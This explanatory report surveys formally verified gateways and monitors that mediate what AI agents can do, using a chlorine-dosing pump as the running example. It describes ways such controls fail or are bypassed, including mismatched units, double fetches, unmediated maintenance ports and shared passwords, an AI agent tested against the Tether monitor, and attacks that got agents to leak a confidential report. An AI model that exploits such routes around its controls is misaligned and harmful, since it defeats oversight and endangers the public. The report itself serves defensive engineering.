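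Permissions come in two ordered lists, one for the user and one that sets a ceiling for the application. Both lists must cover a call. In each list, the core deducts from the first permission that matches the call and has allowance left. The order of permissions can therefore matter, as Shivakumar and colleagues show with a task that is allowed to delete two objects, A and B, once each.

| | Original policy | After widening the first permission |
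|---|---|---|
| First permission | Delete B, once | Delete A or B, once |
| Second permission | Delete A, once | Delete A, once |
| Agent deletes A, then B | Both succeed | A uses up the first permission, so the core refuses to delete B |
| Agent deletes A twice | The core refuses the second deletion | Both succeed |

The new policy looks more generous, but it blocks a legitimate workflow and allows a forbidden one.

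A better rule for choosing which permission to use can't always help. Suppose one permission allows A or B, another allows A or C, and each can be used once. If the agent starts with A, the core has to use up one of them without knowing whether B or C comes next, and either choice could block the next action. The pump avoids this problem because it has only one daily total, but a waterworks with a general allowance and a separate emergency reserve might not.

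Before a policy is changed, Agenra can check that the new version allows every sequence of calls the old one allowed. As in a refinement proof, it pairs the counters of the old policy with those of the new one. For each pair, whenever the old policy can charge a call, the new one must be able to charge it too, and the resulting counters must again form a pair. For simple changes, such as raising a quota or adding a permission at the end, a general theorem provides the pairing. For others, a Python program proposes one and Lean checks it, so nobody has to trust the program.

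Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 policy changes. A separate program explored every possible sequence of calls and found that 21 of the changes preserved all workflows. Agenra certified those 21 and none of the other 30. The team wrote these changes itself, so the result doesn't show how many real changes Agenra could certify. Agenra also certified a change from an existing application, Dyad, which had raised its limit on free messages from five to ten. But Agenra's model leaves out that Dyad refunds failed messages and resets the limit after a while.

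A change that preserves existing workflows can still be unsafe. In an application that sends a report, Agenra certified raising the email limit from one to two, which allowed a second approved email that the task was meant to rule out. It would also certify raising the pump's limit from 30 L to 60 L. Agenra's bounded search can find forbidden sequences, such as one that sends a second email. The search took less than a second to explore all sequences of up to six events, but over two and a half minutes for up to eight, so it suits only short workflows.

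The proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time. Agenra enforces this by locking out the next call until it has processed the result of the current one. This prevents the pump's race, but if the waterworks ran two copies of the gateway with separate records, each could release 30 L. The lock also means that if a dose call returned only when the pump had finished, a stop command would have to wait behind it, so stops need their own route.

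In trials with AI agents, Agenra showed little advantage over simpler software. Fixed attacks got one unprotected model to send a confidential report in 15 of 20 runs, and another in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero, but so did a guard that the team wrote by hand for this task. The main reason to use Agenra is that Lean can analyse its rules when they change.

### Tether: running records of sensitive data

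Tether, the monitor that labels files by sensitivity, keeps a running record of the agent's privileges, a label for each file and network address, and one label covering everything the agent has read so far. The labels, from lowest to highest, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, each have a rule for updating the record. For example, when an agent reads a file with a higher label than its own, the agent's label rises to match the file's.

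Suppose an agent must never read secret data. A simplified policy would contain this rule:

```
rule restrict_secret_read : on read(file, key)
  if label(file, key) ≤ Sensitive
  then allow else deny
```

A similar rule covers data from the network. The invariant is that the agent's label never exceeds Sensitive. Only reading a file or receiving network data can raise the label, and both rules block anything labelled Secret. The new label is the higher of the agent's current label and the data's label. Both are at most Sensitive, so the new label is too, and the invariant holds after every step. This is the same induction as for the pump's total.

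Sistla and colleagues proved four general properties of the policy language in Lean:

- Adding more permissive rules never overrides a refusal.
- If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can bypass the second.
- The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.
- A refused action leaves the record unchanged.

Order can matter in Agenra but not in Tether because Tether's rules don't get used up. The team also proved seven invariants about the 24-rule policy in its experiments, including that secret data never leaves the local machine. A language model searches for a proof of each invariant or a sequence of actions that breaks it, and Lean checks the result.

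These proofs are about abstract actions, but the agent sends shell commands. Tether therefore runs each command in a sandbox, on a temporary layer over the file system. It records the program's requests to the operating system and translates them into abstract actions, while a proxy holds back network traffic. Tether keeps the file changes if the policy allows everything the command did, and discards them otherwise. This wouldn't work for a pump, because a dose of chlorine can't be undone once it is in the water. A gateway would have to hold back the dose, as Tether's proxy does with network requests.

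No proof covers the translation. Sistla and colleagues tested it by moving data between files in many ways and comparing the inferred actions with the real ones. They also had an AI agent try to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the team had fixed the gaps it found.

Tether blocked all 344 attacks in its two benchmarks of recorded coding-agent runs. It also blocked 74 of the 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, which an operator might have wanted to know. In another 17, a broad search had opened secret files.

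For comparison, Sistla and colleagues tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's policy in its instructions, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs.

The comparison favours Tether in three ways. It includes only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which excludes background programs and databases. It also excludes attacks recognizable only from their content, such as harmful code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. Finally, the team refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks, so new runs might give worse results.

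Tether can't yet count actions or limit their rate, and Sistla and colleagues leave both to future work. It could stop the pump's agent from uploading a customer list, but it couldn't enforce the 30 L limit.

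## Does the checked command, and nothing else, reach the actuator?

The proofs so far end at the gateway's output. They protect the water only if the pump carries out the command the gateway checked and carries out no others. The first condition concerns messages and memory, and the second, called complete mediation, concerns every other way of operating the pump.

### One message, two meanings

Suppose the agent sends dose(3, 60), and the gateway reads rates in millilitres per minute while the driver reads them in litres per hour. The gateway takes the rate as 3 mL/min, or 0.18 L/h, well below the 2 L/h that needs approval. The driver runs the pump at 3 L/h, nearly 17 times the rate the gateway checked. If the agent repeats the command for 24 hours, the gateway records 4.3 L but the pump delivers 72 L, which exceeds the 30 L limit.

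All theorems about the gateway still hold. Every command it released was within the limits as it read them, and its recorded total stayed well below 30 L. Signing the message wouldn't help, because the driver already receives exactly the bytes the gateway sent.

To rule out this fault, an engineer has to prove a property of the gateway and the driver together. Let c be a command with its units, write_G the function that turns the gateway's command into a message, and read_D the driver's parser.

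```
for every command c:        read_D(write_G(c)) = c
```

In the example, c has a rate of 0.18 L/h, the gateway writes it as 3, and the driver reads back 3 L/h, so the equation fails. Testing the gateway's writer against its own parser would not reveal this error, because the two are consistent.

The equation also guarantees that two different commands never share a message. If c₁ and c₂ both produced the message m, the driver's parser would have to return both c₁ and c₂ for m. The parser returns only one result for each message, so c₁ and c₂ must be the same command.

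A second equation runs the other way:

```
for every valid message m:  write_G(read_D(m)) = m
```

A *non-malleable* command format gives each command exactly one valid spelling. If dose(3, 60) and dose(3.0, 60) mean the same command, the parser accepts only one of them, so a repeated command can't pass as a new one just because it is spelled differently.

### Parsers that come with a proof

Microsoft Research's *EverParse* uses these two equations to define correctness for a tool that generates parsers together with proofs about them. The engineer describes a message format in a language called 3D, which resembles the type definitions of C. The pump's dose command could look like this:

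```
typedef struct _Dose {
  UINT8  action           { action == 1 };
  UINT16 rate_ml_per_hour { rate_ml_per_hour <= 4000 };
  UINT16 minutes          { 1 <= minutes && minutes <= 1440 };
} Dose;
```

The five-byte message for 3 L/h and 60 minutes is 01 B8 0B 3C 00, with the low byte of each number first. A driver that read the high byte first would interpret the rate as 47,115 mL/h, so a mismatch in byte order is another way for one message to have two meanings. If the gateway and the driver both use code generated from this description, they can't use different byte orders.

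*Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) explains how EverParse translates the description into F*, a programming language designed for proofs, and then into C. The paper's main theorem links three readings of the description: a set of values, a mathematical function from bytes to those values, and a program that checks bytes in memory. The program refines the function, so it accepts exactly the messages that the description allows. The generated code also never reads outside the message, and its arithmetic never overflows. EverParse also rejects any condition in the description that could overflow, the kind of fault that let the pump's agent order a dose lasting four thousand years.

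Handwritten parsers often fail at this. Swamy and colleagues cite a Linux file that reads internet packet headers. In 2019, after the file had been in the kernel for about twenty years, somebody added a missing check on the length of one field.

Microsoft uses EverParse in a setting much like the pump's. Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines, must accept messages from guest machines that may be malicious. By 2022, generated parsers had replaced handwritten ones for nearly 100 kinds of message in four of its protocols. According to slides published by the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, this code now checks every network packet that passes through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and Microsoft's Azure cloud. EverParse generated 30,000 lines of C from about 6,000 lines of description, and the proofs took 82 seconds. According to an abstract from LangSec, a workshop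 on parsing and security, people have also used EverParse for security certificates and for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

Agents usually send nested text, which fits poorly into fixed layouts. Project Everest's *Verified efficient parsing for binary data formats* lists a 2025 extension that covers CBOR, a compact binary relative of the JSON text format. Among work by other groups, *VUPER* (2026) presents a verified parser for a format that packs data bit by bit, and mentions Vest, a verified parser written in Rust.

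None of these tools tracks units. EverParse treats `rate_ml_per_hour` only as a name, so a driver whose author ignored the unit in that name could still run the pump at the wrong speed. The engineer has to give the number a unit in the driver's specification and prove that the conversion is correct, or measure what the pump delivers.

A similar gap exists where generated code meets the rest of the program. An engineer can attach small actions to a format, such as copying each field into a variable as soon as the parser has accepted it. EverParse proves that these actions use memory safely, but not that they do what the engineer intended, so it would accept an action that copied the minutes into the variable for the rate. In its guidance on embedded devices, MITRE, a US research organization, warns of errors at this boundary and says that even a trivial edit to the generated code voids the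 guarantees.

### Changes after the check

Two programs on one computer often exchange data through shared memory because it is fast. Suppose the agent writes its five-byte command into memory that the gateway can read. The gateway reads a rate of 3,000 mL/h, finds it acceptable, and then reads the same memory again to pass the command to the driver. If the agent has changed the rate in between, the driver receives a command that nobody checked. Programmers call this a *double fetch*, one of a wider class of faults in which data change between the check and the use.

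Locking the memory would prevent the input from changing after it is checked, but a parser can't always lock memory that belongs to an untrusted program. EverParse instead guarantees that the code it generates reads each byte at most once. Slides from LangSec describe the result as validation on a "logical snapshot" of the input.

Suppose the agent changes both the rate and the minutes while the parser is running. The parser might read the old rate and the new minutes, a combination that was never in memory at one time. The parser's result still applies to that combination. The pump gets the command that the gateway checked, as long as the gateway passes on the values it read and doesn't reread them from shared memory. Swamy and colleagues prove the read-once property for each building block of their parsers and show that combining blocks preserves it.

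The proof covers only the parser's own reads. Swamy and colleagues note that C programs often validate a fixed-length message and then read its fields directly from the original memory. If the sender can still write to that memory, the fields may change between validation and the second read, and the proof no longer helps. The pump's gateway should therefore copy the rate and the minutes while parsing, and use only the copies for the policy check, the log and the message to the driver. The same applies to a command that waits in a file or a queue. Copying does not protect against changes in the flow of water after the check.

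### Why the gateway's code can't prove mediation

No theorem about the gateway's code can imply complete mediation, because complete mediation also depends on what else can reach the actuator. Two waterworks could run identical gateway code. At one, the only cable to the pump comes from the gateway's driver. At the other, the pump also has a network port that the agent's server can reach. Any theorem about the code is true at both sites, but complete mediation holds only at the first.

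Moon and Varshney therefore assume it, under the name *effect exclusivity*, and leave it to other isolation measures, such as sandboxes.

One can state the condition precisely by drawing a map. Each program, device and account is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first can send something to the second or change it. Mediation is complete if every path from the agent to the pump goes through the gateway. A short program can check this on a map with thousands of points by deleting the gateway and looking for any remaining path. Making sure that the map has every arrow is harder.

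At the waterworks, a first map might omit these:

| Other route | How it avoids the gateway | Measure that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance port | A technician's laptop can set the rate on the pump's controller directly | A key switch that keeps the port disconnected unless somebody on site turns it |
| Shared password | The controller obeys anyone with the password, and the agent's server holds a copy | A new key that only the gateway holds |
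| Second controller | An old timer can start the same pump, and anyone on the plant's network can change its settings | A selector switch that lets one controller at a time drive the pump, and a network that keeps the agent away from the timer |
| Common memory | The agent runs on the same computer and can write where the driver reads | An operating system that keeps their memory apart |
| The gateway's own files | The agent's account has the right to replace the program or its policy | A separate computer, or an account without that right |

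If the pump's controller accepts only commands signed with a key that the gateway alone holds, an agent that reaches the pump through a forgotten network cable can send it messages but can't operate it. Ciliberto and colleagues build their Airlock on this idea. The Airlock holds whatever the contract protects, such as money or a passport. The agent can ask it to send the passport to an approved consulate but never receives the passport's contents. The agent could still operate the pump through a maintenance port that skips the signature check, so the waterworks needs the switch as well.

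A proof about code stays valid until the code changes, but a contractor can make the map of paths to the actuator wrong at any time by plugging in a modem. Someone therefore has to inspect the wiring and the accounts regularly, and after every change to the plant.

People belong on the map too. If the agent can message the staff, and an operator can set the pump by hand, the agent has a path to the pump through the operator. Software can't remove that path, but the pump itself can have a physical limit on its rate.

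### seL4: proving part of the map

Inside one computer, the operating system decides which components can communicate, and formal proof can provide strong assurance about this. seL4 is a *microkernel*, an operating-system core reduced to the functions that need full control of the hardware. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in a mainstream operating system. Programs on seL4 run as separate components. To use anything outside itself, a component needs a *capability*, which combines a reference to an object with the rights to use it. The kernel stores the capabilities, so a component can't forge one.

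With the agent, the gateway and the driver as three components, the pump's computer could have this policy:

```
agent:    may send on channel 1
gateway:  may receive on channel 1 and send on channel 2
driver:   may receive on channel 2 and write to the pump's registers
```

The registers are the memory addresses through which software controls the device. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved two theorems about policies like this one. *Integrity* means that whatever a component does, the only things that change are those the policy lets it change. *Authority confinement* means that no component gains rights beyond the policy. Together they support an induction:

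- At the start, only the driver has the right to write to the pump's registers.
- By authority confinement, no step gives that right to the agent or the gateway.
- By integrity, no step of the agent or the gateway changes the registers.

The same reasoning shows that the agent never sends on channel 2, so every command the driver receives comes from the gateway. The integrity theorem does not restrict what the gateway sends the driver, but the release theorem shows that the gateway sends only permitted commands. Neither proof requires examining the agent, which could be a complete Linux system with millions of lines of code.

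The theorems hold only for policies that give no untrusted component full control over another. If one component can pass capabilities to another, the two count as a single component in the proof, because either could give the other rights it shouldn't have. Channel 1 must therefore carry only data. Sewell and colleagues finished the 10,500-line proof in four months, with about ten person-months of work, and found nothing in the kernel that broke integrity.

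They could work so quickly because an earlier proof had shown that the C code refines an abstract specification, so they proved their theorems about the specification and carried them over to the code. That earlier proof took most of the work. Heiser gives 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, not counting tools that other projects could reuse. *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, gives about 25 person-years. Heiser adds that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, which is a strong reason to keep a kernel or a gateway small.

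Murray and colleagues then proved *confidentiality*. If the gateway holds the pump's key and the policy lets no information flow from the gateway to the agent, the theorem guarantees that changing the key changes nothing the agent observes, so the agent can't learn anything about the key. The proof assumes that all programs running on top of the kernel are malicious, work together, and know all the code. A real gateway has to tell the agent whether it accepted a command, so the policy must allow that flow, and the theorem no longer rules out a gateway that leaks the key in its replies. The driver could hold the key instead, since it never answers the agent.

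The confidentiality theorem doesn't cover timing, so an agent might learn something about a secret from how long an operation takes, even if it can't read any of the secret. The integrity guarantee has no such exception, and integrity matters more than confidentiality for the pump.

### What the seL4 proofs cover in 2026

Each proof applies to particular processors and settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with results since announced in its *seL4 News*. A dash means the Foundation lists no finished proof.

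| Configuration | Code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Yes | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except one optimized path | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, with time budgets | Yes, since 2026 | – | – |
| 64-bit x86, as in most servers | Yes, without the optimized path | – | – |

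Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports a further proof, for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, that the compiled program matches the C code. On one 32-bit Arm board, the proofs also cover the start-up program that hands out the capabilities. The induction about the pump begins with that program, because a wrong capability at the start makes the first line false. On any other hardware, somebody has to check the initial capabilities another way.

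The version with time budgets is useful for a machine that must always be able to stop. It can limit an agent to, say, a fifth of the processor's time, so that a busy agent can't delay the driver when a stop command arrives. So far, the integrity proof is finished only for the version without time budgets.

All the proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core. They also assume that the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level code are correct. The notes to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describe fixes to faults in such code.

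The proofs' assumption about direct memory access directly concerns mediation. This feature lets many devices, such as network cards, write to memory without going through the processor. seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that such a device could overwrite the kernel, so the proofs hold only if there are no such devices or their drivers never misuse them. Special hardware can restrict which memory a device reaches, but none of the verified configurations includes it. If the agent's component controlled the network card, it could use the card to write to memory outside its own, and the map would need another arrow for that access. The waterworks could verify the card's driver or choose a card without direct memory access.

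seL4 is also laborious to use, because it comes with no file system, network software or device drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Even so, the Chinese carmaker NIO has shipped it in production cars since 2024, and ready-made systems such as LionsOS now supply many of the missing parts.

### A gate that joins both halves

In *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) combine EverParse with seL4 in a gate for web requests. They argue that serious flaws in commercial security gateways keep coming from errors in reading requests, such as two components interpreting the same address differently, even though the written policies were correct. They therefore turn the access decision into a parsing problem.

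The gate packs everything it needs into 75 bytes: the user's role and permissions, the number of recent requests, eight rules of eight bytes each, and the request. The format description requires at least one rule to match. EverParse generates a parser that accepts the bytes only if they meet this condition, so a message that parses is an authorized request. The theorem covers all byte values, so an administrator can change the contents of the rules without a new proof. Different inputs always produce different bytes. The user's role comes only from the component that handles logins, so nobody can obtain a higher role by writing it into a request.

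The drawback is a very simple policy language. It can compare roles and match exact addresses but can't add up volumes, so it couldn't enforce the pump's daily limit without an extension and new proofs. Proofs also take more time and memory as the number of rules grows. Eight rules took 19 seconds, 24 took over four minutes, and at 32 the solver ran out of memory. Splitting a longer list into groups of eight avoids the problem.

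A short piece of unverified code copies each value to its place among the 75 bytes. If the code put a value in the wrong place, the parser would work correctly but check the wrong data. Iammongkol and colleagues tested this code and kept it free of branches so that people can check it by eye.

They state that their theorem does not prove that every request reaches the gate or that no unverified component alters the 75 bytes. They rely on seL4 for both. Eight components run on it, and the unverified network software can't access the gate's memory. But they used a version of seL4 without the full set of proofs, on an x86 processor, for which the seL4 Foundation lists no integrity proof. The design shows how to combine the theorem about the gate with seL4's protections, but getting the whole guarantee would require moving it to another processor.

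### Quark: a small kernel among untrusted parts

A web browser has the same problem as the pump's computer. It runs untrusted code, and that code must not read the user's banking data. *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification* describes Quark, a browser built around a small kernel that Jang, Tatlock and Lerner wrote and verified in the theorem prover Coq, now called Rocq. This kernel is part of the browser and runs on top of an ordinary operating system.

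Everything complicated runs outside the kernel, including the code that draws pages, runs scripts and decodes images. Each of these parts runs in a sandbox that lets it communicate only with the kernel. A tab has to send the kernel a request to open a network connection or read a cookie. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe a design in which only the kernel can perform privileged actions.

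Jang and colleagues proved that the kernel of UC San Diego's *Quark* browser prevents tabs from interfering with one another, stops the wrong site from reading or changing cookies, and keeps the address bar trustworthy. The proofs allow the untrusted parts to send any request, just as Moon and Varshney's model allows the agent to. The kernel is a few hundred lines long and guards about a million lines that did not have to be verified.

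Quark's proof covers the kernel that mediates each tab's requests, but it assumes that the sandboxes work. If a sandbox had a hole, a tab could reach the network without going through the kernel, and every theorem about the kernel would still be true. The seL4 proofs do cover the isolation between components, but they leave the mediator to whoever builds on seL4.

Keeping the kernel small also meant leaving out some features. According to a UC San Diego news release, Quark could run Gmail and Facebook, but it didn't support third-party cookies and sometimes enforced non-standard rules. An agent gateway would face the same trade-off with each new kind of action.

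### HACMS: attackers on board

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had professional attackers test software of this kind on real vehicles. The programme, HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), began in 2012. Its aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

At first, a red team of attackers could take control of the quadcopter. Researchers then rebuilt its software, writing much of it in languages that prevent common memory errors. The red team tried again with access to the source code and could no longer take control.

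The helicopter trial is closer to the case of an AI agent, because the attackers started inside the system. The researchers had moved the software on the helicopter's mission computer to seL4 and put an ordinary Linux system, which handled a camera, in a separate component. The red team was given control of that Linux system. The team could disrupt that component but couldn't break out of it or interfere with the flight.

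Heiser reports that DARPA brought a drone running seL4 to the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021 and invited people to steal it, and that nobody compromised the system.

These trials tested assumptions behind the kernel proofs, such as those about the drivers, the start-up code and the way engineers had divided the system into components. But testers with limited time can miss flaws, and the rebuilt aircraft differed from the originals in several ways, so the results can't show how much the proofs contributed. The red team also had to break out of its component to do harm, whereas an agent that runs a pump can use its legitimate channel to the gateway to request any dose the policy permits, even if its component is perfectly isolated.

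## Does a permitted command keep the machine safe, and what happens after a refusal?

A dose that passed every check can become unsafe when the flow of water falls. At 100 m³/h, dose(4, 60) adds 4 mg/L of chlorine, which is the limit, but at 25 m³/h it adds 16 mg/L. All the theorems so far still hold, because they are about commands and only the flow has changed.

Robots have the same problem. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (GRASP Lab, University of Pennsylvania, 2026), the roboticist Pappas points out that it is fine to pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The command to the arm could be identical in both cases.

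### A guard that leaves room for the flow to fall

The limit 100 × r / Q ≤ 4 is equivalent to r ≤ 0.04 × Q, where r is the rate in L/h and Q the flow in m³/h. To keep within it until the next check, the gateway has to use the lowest flow that could occur before then. Suppose it checks once a minute, and the flow can fall by at most 20 m³/h in that time. The guard becomes:

```
r ≤ 0.04 × (Q − 20)
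```

At a flow of 100, this allows 3.2 L/h. If the flow falls to 80 before the next check, that rate adds exactly 4 mg/L.

The flow meter may also be wrong. If it can be off by 5 m³/h, a reading of 100 could mean a true flow of 95, which could fall to 75 within the minute. The guard then has to subtract both amounts:

```
r ≤ 0.04 × (Q − 25)
```

This formula allows 3.0 L/h at a reading of 100. At a reading of 25 or less, the gateway may allow only a rate of zero. The rule for these low readings needs a separate clause because at a reading of 20 the formula gives a limit of 0.04 × (−5) = −0.2, which would rule out even zero.

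Each part of the guard depends on a physical assumption.

| Part of the guard | What it assumes | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | The solution contains 100 g/L, and the pump delivers the rate it is set to | A stronger batch of solution |
| Q | The meter measures the water that receives the chlorine, and the reading is current | A branch pipe that someone opens between the meter and the pump |
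| 20 | Nothing cuts the flow faster than this | A burst main |
| 5 | The meter is never further off than this | Deposits on the sensor |
| One minute | The next check happens on time, and the pump obeys at once | An overloaded computer |

The margin can make the chlorine dose too low, which is also a hazard. At a reading of 30, the guard allows only 0.2 L/h, or about 0.7 mg/L. Checking more often allows a smaller margin. If the flow never falls faster than 20 m³/h per minute, it falls by at most 2 m³/h in six seconds, so a gateway that checks every six seconds can use 0.04 × (Q − 7). At a reading of 30, that allows 0.92 L/h, or about 3 mg/L, but the gateway has ten times as many deadlines to meet.

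### Proving the guard

The earlier proofs went from one step of a program to the next. This one also has to cover the time between steps, when the flow changes continuously. Engineers call a combination of program steps and continuous change a *hybrid system*. *Differential dynamic logic* is a logic for proving properties of such systems, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for it. Written informally, a model of the pump looks like this:

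```
start with r = 0, then repeat:
  sense:    Q := any reading within 5 of the true flow F
  control:  r := 0, or any rate from 0 to 0.04 × (Q − 25);  t := 0
  physics:  F falls by at most 20 per minute, t rises by 1 per minute,
            for any length of time while t ≤ 1 and F ≥ 0
prove:      100 × r ≤ 4 × F at every moment
```

Here t is the number of minutes since the last check. The agent may choose any rate that passes the guard, and the water may behave in any way the assumptions allow. The physics step can end at any moment up to a minute, so the theorem covers the whole minute.

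The proof uses the invariant that either r = 0 or r ≤ 0.04 × (F − 20 × (1 − t)). Here, F − 20 × (1 − t) is the lowest the flow could be at the next check.

- Just after a check, t = 0. The true flow F is at least Q − 5, so F − 20 is at least Q − 25. The guard therefore gives r ≤ 0.04 × (F − 20), as the invariant requires.
- As time passes, F loses at most 20 per minute, while 20 × t gains exactly 20. The expression in the brackets never decreases, and r stays the same, so the invariant still holds.
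- Because t never exceeds 1, the expression is at most F. So r ≤ 0.04 × F, which is the limit on added chlorine.

If r = 0, the limit holds at any flow. Applying the limit requires knowing how fast the flow can fall, but not predicting how it will vary.

### From the model to a running check

The model says "any rate that passes the guard", but the waterworks runs a particular program with an AI agent inside. ModelPlex, a feature of KeYmaera X, connects the two by turning a proved model into a formula that a computer can check after every decision. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, explain how. ModelPlex starts from the question of whether the model could have made the observed step. It then works through the control part of the model, proving each simplification, until only arithmetic is left. For the pump, the result would be roughly:

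```
(r_new = 0  or  0 ≤ r_new ≤ 0.04 × (Q − 25))   and   t_new = 0
```

The formula uses only values from before and after the decision, so whatever makes the decision can be a black box. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the method to a car that a neural network drives on a highway. In a simpler example, a car at position p drives at a chosen velocity v for a time T. The check is essentially p + T × v > 0, which keeps the car from reaching position zero before the next decision.

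ModelPlex also produces a check on the physical world, which Bohrer and colleagues call the *plant monitor*. Suppose the meter reads 100 and the pump runs at 3.0 L/h. If the assumptions are true, the flow a minute later is at least 75 and the meter reads at least 70. A reading of 60 would prove that one of the assumptions is false. A reading of 72 would be inconclusive, because the true flow could be anywhere from 67 to 77, and a cautious monitor would raise an alarm then too.

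If the agent picks a bad rate, Bohrer and colleagues' program substitutes a *fallback* that the proof covers, such as a rate of zero. But if the proof's assumptions about the world fail, no proof covers what happens next. The program raises an alarm and hands control to unverified, best-effort code.

ModelPlex's formulas are about real numbers, which a computer can't store exactly. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives this as the reason for VeriPhy, a series of tools that takes a proved model all the way to machine code:

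1. An engineer proves the model safe in KeYmaera X. A separate checker, itself proved correct in the theorem prover Isabelle, goes through the proof again.
2. ModelPlex builds a *sandbox*, a control loop that runs the untrusted controller, checks its decisions and contains the fallback. A proof shows that the sandbox is as safe as the model.
3. VeriPhy replaces each real number with two 32-bit whole numbers, one below it and one above. Another proof shows that any comparison that comes out true for these intervals is true for the real numbers.
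4. A compiler for the language CakeML, which also has a correctness proof, produces the machine code.

The intervals sometimes leave a comparison undecided. If the interval for Q is 99 to 101, the highest safe rate is between 2.96 and 3.04 L/h, so the program can't determine whether 3.0 L/h is safe and uses the fallback. A number too large for 32 bits becomes "infinity" instead of wrapping round to zero. Treating it as infinity would have stopped the agent's four-thousand-year dose.

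Bohrer and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor. The robot could drive at up to 25 cm/s, and its program made a decision at least every 220 milliseconds, so it could cover 5.5 cm between decisions. The monitor therefore allowed it to keep driving only if the nearest obstacle was at least that far away. One test used a deliberately faulty controller that accelerated to full speed near an obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm short of it. They also generated sandboxes for a train controller and a model of accelerating motion.

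The guarantee still has a sizeable trusted base, which includes KeYmaera X's arithmetic solver, the drivers for the sensor and motors, and the memory separation between the sandbox and the untrusted controller. A kernel like seL4 could provide that separation. The theorem about the compiled program also assumes exact sensor readings. The robot's sensor could be off by 3 cm, so the team added a safety margin of about that size. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors don't reveal the whole state.

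*Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* reports that follow-up work covers robots that drive through a series of waypoints. *HELIX* (2026) presents another verified route from control systems towards machine code, through the LLVM compilers' intermediate language.

### A wrong reading that looks normal

If the flow meter sticks at 100 while the real flow drops to 25, a rate of 3.0 L/h adds 12 mg/L. The guard passes at every check. The plant monitor also passes, because a steady reading is consistent with the model. Or's review of AI-driven machines calls this a *silent failure*, in which the system confidently authorizes an action based on a false picture of the world, and nothing crashes or reports an error.

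Or's general rule for uncertain measurements is to authorize an action only if it would be safe in every state consistent with the evidence. The 5 m³/h allowance for meter error applies this rule to the pump. Or's example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s. It needs 0.95 m of free space: 0.30 m for the distance it travels before reacting, 0.45 m for braking, and a margin of 0.20 m. If a pallet blocks the robot's view and only 0.8 m of free space can be confirmed, the gateway should refuse the motion, regardless of the AI model's confidence.

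The same rule applies when readings stop arriving. Each minute without a new reading adds 20 m³/h to the possible fall in flow. After a last reading of 100 m³/h, the highest permitted rate drops each minute from 3.0 L/h to 2.2, 1.4 and 0.6, reaching zero after four minutes. This works only if the gateway has the true age of each reading, so it would fail if a meter kept resending its last value with a new timestamp.

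The waterworks could protect against a stuck meter by installing three and using the middle reading. If at least two are within 5 m³/h of the true flow, the middle reading is too, because it either comes from a working meter or lies between the readings of two working meters. So the guard's proof still holds when any one meter fails. It no longer holds if two meters go wrong together, for example because air in the pipe affects all of them, or because the agent can write to the network that carries their readings.

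*AuthGuard-R* controls which sources may change which values. Every value that reaches the robot's planner is labeled with its source, such as "operator", "trusted sensor" or "camera". A trusted sensor may update the robot's position, but text that the camera reads on a sign can't change the destination. The label doesn't show that a value is correct, so readings from a stuck flow meter would still be labeled "trusted sensor".

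### What happens after a refusal

A fail-closed gateway releases no command when a check fails, produces an error or doesn't finish. This is usually what people want for a payment, since the money stays where it is, but a pump that is already running keeps running.

Suppose the gateway crashes ten minutes into dose(3, 600), a ten-hour dose. If the flow later falls to 25 m³/h, the pump adds an unsafe 12 mg/L until the ten hours are over. The gateway has failed closed, meaning it releases no commands, so an operator can't stop the pump through it.

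A fail-safe design instead moves the machine to a safe physical state, which may require a command, so refusing a stop is dangerous. If the gateway wrongly allows a stop, the water goes without chlorine until someone restarts the pump, but wrongly refusing one lets an overdose continue until the dose ends, possibly for hours. A stop should therefore work without an approval or a login, and even when the log is full. Operators also need a switch that cuts the pump's power without relying on software.

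Stopping is unsafe for some machines. A drone that stops its motors in the air will crash, and a waterworks that stops its chlorine pump may send out untreated water. Engineers have to decide on a safe state for each machine.

#### Permissions that lapse

Permissions that expire, which engineers often call *leases*, are one way to stop the pump without sending a command. The gateway could authorize the pump for one minute at a time, check the flow again, and renew the permission only if the guard still holds. The ten-hour dose would then need up to 600 permissions. If the gateway crashes or someone cuts the network cable, the pump stops when its current permission runs out.

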